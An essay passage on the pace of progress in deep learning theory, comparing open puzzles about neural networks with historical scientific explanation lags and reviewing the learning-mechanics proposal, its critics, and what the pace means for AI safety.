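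A partial theory of why the Sun shines was enough to estimate its lifetime. By 1920 Francis Aston's measurements had shown that a helium nucleus weighs about 0.7% less than the four hydrogen nuclei that could form it, and Arthur Eddington argued that the missing mass becomes sunlight. The Sun has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms and radiates away about 4.2 billion kilograms per second. If a tenth of that mass turns from hydrogen into helium, the Sun loses 1.4 × 10²⁷ kilograms, enough to shine for about ten billion years. This is close to the modern figure, though Eddington didn't know how the nuclei combine.

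Lord Kelvin had made a similar calculation in the 19th century and got about 20 million years. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old, more than 200 times that. His arithmetic was sound, but he assumed that the Sun shines because it is slowly shrinking. He didn't know about nuclear energy, and more classical mechanics would not have corrected his estimate. Biology and fossils, which required a much older Earth, suggested that he was wrong, but nothing in his theory did. The essayist compares this to the random-label experiment of 2016, which showed from outside the theory that the classical bounds were missing something.

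Eddington could ignore the details of fusion because the total energy depends only on the masses before and after, whereas Kelvin had left out the main source of energy. A partial theory is therefore useful if the missing part has little effect on the quantity being calculated, but this is hard to know in advance. Vaintrob's argument is a good reason to keep working on simplified networks, but it doesn't show that any particular one includes what matters. Within days, the essayist became somewhat more optimistic, mainly because of work on very wide and very deep networks, and wrote *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*.

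### Choosing a comparison

Neural network researchers have advantages that most of these scientists lacked. They wrote the training rule themselves, so they don't have to wait for someone to discover the underlying laws, as physicists had to wait for quantum mechanics. They can also record every weight and repeat a run with one change, whereas Davis's detector captured less than one neutrino a day.

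Mercury's orbit was the same in 1915, when general relativity explained its anomaly, as in 1859, when the anomaly was reported. The networks that engineers use change every few years, so an explanation can arrive after most people have stopped using the method it explains, as may happen with batch normalization. Networks also learn from photographs and text, which nobody knows how to describe simply, whereas physicists study objects such as electrons, which are all identical. A commenter on *Quick paper review*, a forum post about the paper by Simon and colleagues, concludes that the field needs more theory about data, because theorists have had difficulty with the largest language models.

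The best comparison therefore depends on the puzzle.

| Kind of puzzle | Closest cases | Lags in years |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of the training rule, such as the edge of stability | Fractional quantum Hall effect, superconductivity after 1926, high-temperature superconductivity | 1 to more than 40 |
| Formulas with unexplained numbers, such as scaling laws | Hydrogen's wavelengths, Kepler's first laws of planetary motion (1609 to 1687) | 28 to 78 |
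| Methods that work, such as Adam | Aspirin, scurvy, steam engines | 74 to 185 |
| Behaviour that depends on what the network has learned, such as in-context learning | Mendel's ratios, anaesthesia | 37 to more than 180 |

Training methods can probably be explained faster than remedies and engines were. Vane's explanation of aspirin depended on decades of biochemistry unrelated to the drug. By contrast, anyone can remove learning-rate warmup from a training run and see what happens, and warmup had a tested explanation after seven years. The biological cases are a better comparison for learned behaviour, because in both, researchers can find a part that matters without knowing how it produces the behaviour of the whole.

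Like the lists of conjectures, these ranges cover only puzzles that people remember. *Testing Big Bang Nucleosynthesis* compares three disagreements between the planets' observed and predicted orbits. One led to the discovery of Neptune, one came from inaccurate data, and the one in Mercury's orbit required a new theory of gravity. Mercury's is the famous one, so a list of famous anomalies contains too many that required a new theory and too few that came from inaccurate data.

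Within each row of the table, the longest lag is two to more than 40 times the shortest, so the comparison can't usefully forecast how long a single puzzle will take to explain. It can show whether a delay is unusual. Why overparameterized networks generalize has been an open question for 31 years, which is as long as it took to explain superconductivity after the arrival of quantum mechanics.

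## Whether explanation is getting faster: the arguments and past forecasts

Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that a theory of deep learning is already taking shape. They call it learning mechanics because it would describe how a network moves through its possible settings during training, much as classical mechanics describes how objects move. It would predict overall quantities such as loss and sharpness rather than track individual weights.

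### Grounds for optimism

Their first premise is that experimenters can measure everything about training, so they can quickly test a proposed law. They see the complexity of both the data and the network as the obstacle.

They also argue that parts of the theory already make numerical predictions. In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues worked out exactly how linear networks with several layers learn, given simplified data and carefully chosen starting weights. Such a network learns each component of the relation between inputs and outputs separately. If s is the strength of a component and a is how much of it the network has learned, a grows at the rate 2a(s − a). Starting from 0.01, a component of strength 4 is half learned after about 0.75 units of time, and one of strength 1 after about 2.3. The network therefore learns strong components first, and ordinary networks also tend to learn simple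 patterns before complicated ones.

The most practical example is a rule for scaling hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training. The best learning rate usually falls as a network gets wider, and searching for it on a huge network takes a lot of computation. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, and each unit in a hidden layer adds up as many inputs as the previous layer has units. If the moves all push the sum in the same direction, doubling the width doubles the change in the sum. Halving the learning rate of the hidden layers cancels this, so a rate of 0.01 at a width of 256 becomes 0.000625 at a width of 4,096. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out corrections for every layer and called the result the maximal update parameterization, or µP. In 2022 they showed that engineers can tune a small network with µP and use the same settings for a large one.

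Simon and colleagues also answer the objection that decades of work have produced no theory. They point out that large, successful networks are recent and have attracted physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists, and that theorists now check their ideas by experiment. Imbue, a company that supports the research, added when introducing their paper that theories of infinitely wide networks are more relevant now that real ones reach widths of 10,000. Major sciences also usually took at least several decades to develop, but this is equally consistent with a theory that is ten years away and one that is a hundred years away.

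The paper lists ten open directions that its authors expect such a theory to solve in the next decade, so by about 2036. Four are fairly easy to check: predicting the exponents of scaling laws in advance, explaining why sharpness rises and how it affects generalization, explaining why some training algorithms work better than others, and eliminating hyperparameters. The other six are harder to grade. Three are to find solvable models of deep nonlinear learning, develop a theory of natural data, and formally define the features that networks learn. The remaining three are to define precisely the sense in which different large models learn similar representations, determine whether training favours functions that are simple in some exact sense, and determine whether finite networks are best understood as approximations to infinite ones.

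Simon and colleagues think the theory should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. Its uses would include greatly reducing tuning, providing tools for designing datasets and giving AI safety firmer foundations. To be humble, the theory should state where it fails, which they expect to happen in many small, handcrafted cases.

### What the critics dispute

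In *Quick paper review*, an Alignment Forum post, LawrenceC accepts that there may be some theory but doubts that it will be broad or useful. LawrenceC thinks researchers have mainly used learning mechanics to produce more learning mechanics, by deriving results that experiments had already shown. The exception is hyperparameter scaling, though LawrenceC says researchers can also find those rules by experiment or from a simple toy model.

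The complaint about retrodiction is largely fair, since theorists explained double descent, the plateau at the edge of stability and neural collapse after others had measured them. But some theorists have made real predictions. Li and Arora derived an exponentially growing learning rate that nobody would have tried otherwise, Fang's group predicted that the weights for rare classes would merge, and Varma's group predicted ungrokking. All three teams tested their predictions on networks far smaller than a modern language model.

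There is less evidence about practical use. Imbue says, without giving data, that companies use µP to train production-scale language models. The reviewer, also without giving data, reports hearing from engineers that academic theories of this kind haven't helped with such models.

The reviewer also objects that learning mechanics doesn't try to find the algorithm a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit that network. Simon and colleagues would largely agree. They compare their theory to physics and leave learned algorithms to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained network's internal parts, which they compare to biology. So the disagreement is mostly about whether their theory alone should be called "a scientific theory of deep learning".

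A commenter under *Quick paper review* called for more theory about data and credited existing theory with exposing the need for it. We can see that writing Ruby is closer to writing Python than to designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows how to calculate this from the loss functions of the three tasks.

The reviewer replied that the random-label experiment of 2016 had already shown that a theory must account for what the network is asked to learn, so ten more years of mathematics deserve little credit for showing it again. The reviewer added that much simpler toy models of how networks store overlapping features had led to methods used by at least one leading AI company. The reviewer also saw no reason to expect a theory of data to succeed where a theory of learning had failed, since generalization depends on the learner too. Simon and colleagues say the field needs both theories. That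 seems right, but it makes the project larger, and the theory of data is less developed than the theory of learning.

### Whether recent puzzles are explained faster

Recent puzzles have not been around long enough to have long lags, so a fair way to compare them with older ones is to count how many in each group had a tested explanation within two years of being recognized.

| Puzzles recognized in | Original grading | A test of any part counts | Only tests of the whole count |
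|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 (7 puzzles) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2020–2025 (8 puzzles) | 6 | 6 | 2 |

On the original grading, the difference is large. If the two groups had the same prospects, a difference this large in favour of the later group would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. But the gap shrinks if early tests of batch normalization and warmup count, to three of seven in the earlier group against six of eight in the later one. If only complete tests count, there are too few cases to compare.

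The kind of puzzle also changed. The earlier group includes broad questions, such as why large networks generalize and why Adam works so well. The later group consists mostly of specific behaviours already isolated in a controlled experiment, and these are easier to test.

To show that explanation is getting faster, researchers would have to set in advance a grading standard and a list of puzzles that includes broad questions, then repeat the exercise some years later. Faster answers to the broad questions would be good evidence. If only the narrow questions kept getting quick answers, it would be more likely that researchers had become better at choosing tractable problems.

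### From separate explanations to a theory

Explaining many puzzles produces a general theory only if the explanations can be combined, and some can. The analysis that explained the plateau for gradient descent led to equations for several other training algorithms. The distinction between lazy and rich training, which came from work on very wide networks, helps explain both µP and the delay in grokking.

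Other explanations don't connect in this way. The explanations of the plateau and neural collapse leave out the images, so we can't combine them to predict how well a network will do on new images. A good test would be to use equations that describe one phenomenon to predict a measurement of another, such as calculating from the central flow when a flatter solution will have a lower test error. Nobody has done this for realistic networks.

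It is also unclear what a general theory of deep learning should cover. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), which interviewed a handful of researchers, Preetum Nakkiran pointed out that "deep network" has no suitable definition. If any architecture counts, the theory has to cover all of computational learning, because some architectures can imitate any computer program. A theory limited to today's architectures may not apply to the next one. "Natural" data also lacks a suitable definition. This needn't stop progress, since physicists managed without perfect definitions, but it makes it hard to say when a general theory would be finished.

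### From small networks to large ones

The success of µP is the best evidence that results from small networks can apply to the largest ones. Simon and colleagues describe a more general belief among theorists, the discretization hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a real network approximates an infinitely large one, as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere, and making the network larger mainly reduces the error. The hypothesis would be false if finite size gave networks some general benefit that they couldn't get in any other way.

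µP transfers training settings between models of different widths, but it doesn't explain what the network has learned. Its theory assumes infinite width and reportedly doesn't fully explain why the transfer works so well at practical widths. The record is less encouraging for explanations of learned behaviour. Induction heads account for most in-context learning in small attention-only transformers, but in larger models other heads matter more for few-shot tasks.

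Telgarsky, in *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, shows how far the proofs are from practice. In 2024, Margalit Glasgow proved one of the best results on how gradient descent learns features, for a two-layer network that learns whether two of its inputs differ. The proof fails with standard starting weights or when the rule involves three or more inputs. Theorists partly understand what a third layer adds to a second, but not what further layers add, and GPT-3 has 96 layers. Telgarsky writes that the current theory of depth "provides no practical guidance".

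The systems that need explaining are also changing. Zachary Lipton, whom Goldblum and colleagues also interviewed, said that engineers now combine web text, human feedback and previously trained parts in ways that are especially hard to analyse. The most convincing evidence for a theory of small networks would be a prediction about a frontier model, published before the model's training began. Researchers can already forecast the loss this way using scaling laws, but they do so by extrapolating from smaller runs rather than deriving the forecast from a theory.

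### A list of puzzles from 2019

Older forecasts are another way to test the optimists' view. In 2019 the computer scientist Boaz Barak listed six open puzzles in *Puzzles of modern machine learning*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory. The table shows the furthest stage researchers had reached on each puzzle in 2019 and by October 2026.

| Puzzle | 2019 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Why do networks that could memorize their data generalize? | Model | Model |
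| Why can gradient descent find a low loss at all? | Model | Model |
| Why does performance partly carry over to different data? | None | Candidate |
| Why do tiny changes to an image fool a network? | Candidate, tested in part | Candidate, tested in part |
| What happens inside a trained network? | Candidate | Tested in part |
| Why are natural images and text so learnable? | Candidate | Candidate, tested in part |

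Three of the six are now better explained, but none has a tested explanation as a whole. Progress was clearest on what happens inside the network, where researchers identified the algorithm for modular addition and the induction heads of small transformers. Barak also asked why networks can learn text but struggle to learn simple rules, such as whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Cagnetta answered a small part of this by deriving a scaling exponent from the statistics of text.

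The grades for the third and fourth puzzles are the most open to dispute. Networks did worse on a newly collected version of ImageNet's test set, but those that did best on the old one generally did best on the new one too. John Miller and colleagues offered a candidate theory of such correlations in 2021. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had already proposed in 2019 that networks can be fooled because they rely on patterns that are real but too faint for people to notice. They found that networks trained on images with those patterns removed were harder to fool.

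The second puzzle depends partly on how it is worded. Barak noted that many low-loss solutions generalize badly, so reaching a low loss may not be what needs explaining.

In the comments, a reader who signed as Misha wrote that a reasonably complete analysis was "now within reach". He was right about linear regression, since theorists worked out its double descent curve that year. His forecast was too early for deep networks, as Jackel's 1995 bet had been. Barak guessed that textbooks of the 2030s would not tell readers to run stochastic gradient descent on a standard loss function. In 2026, engineers still train networks with close variants of that method.

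The third forecast could be right even though the two earlier optimistic ones failed. But Simon and colleagues expect answers within ten years to questions that overlap with at least three of Barak's, and none of those has been fully tested in the seven years since his list.

### What researchers said in 2023

The interviews by Goldblum and colleagues show why experts disagree about the pace, although they are not a poll. Kyunghyun Cho, Andrew Gordon Wilson and Nakkiran all said the field had made progress. Cho's example was the vanishing gradient problem, which researchers identified in the early 1990s, studied for a decade and largely solved with skip connections. Wilson said the real crisis was a "failure to acknowledge progress".

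Lipton answered that theory had not caught up with the deep learning of 2014. He also doubted that people had ever understood the older methods as well as they thought. Linear models and kernel machines worked on hard problems only after experts designed good input features by hand, and nobody had a theory of how to do that. Deep networks learn the features themselves, so the unexplained step is now part of the algorithm.

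These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they use different standards for understanding. Wilson counts a phenomenon as understood once a simpler model reproduces it, which is roughly a model explanation. Lipton wants reliable guidance for practitioners, which requires at least a tested explanation. Nakkiran has the loosest standard, arguing that engineers who can guess the effect of a design change must partly understand the system. They do know something, but by that standard people understood aspirin before anyone knew that it blocks prostaglandin production.

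### Why the pace matters to AI safety

Simon and colleagues argue that governments will probably need to regulate AI, and that a technology nobody can clearly describe is hard to regulate. They add that people will have to oversee AI systems unless they trust the systems to police themselves, and that a theory people can read would help. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, draws a parallel with steam engines, which engineers needed to understand scientifically to prevent disasters.

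*Science of Deep Learning*, a research agenda from 2022, makes the same case for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It also proposes tests of whether understanding has improved, such as whether researchers can predict before training if a network will learn a given property, or whether they can find, within an hour, the part of a language model that deals with cars. Tests like these would measure progress on large models more directly than counting explained puzzles.

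A commenter replied that this was one of the least effective things a safety researcher could work on. The commenter argued that many academics had already tried to find out why deep learning works without settling the question, and that any success might make AI more powerful as well as safer. The agenda acknowledges the second point and suggests keeping some results private. The first point has held for broad questions, but researchers answered several narrow ones within two years. Help from AI systems could break the historical trend, and Simon and colleagues expect the breakthroughs to come from scientists who work with AI.
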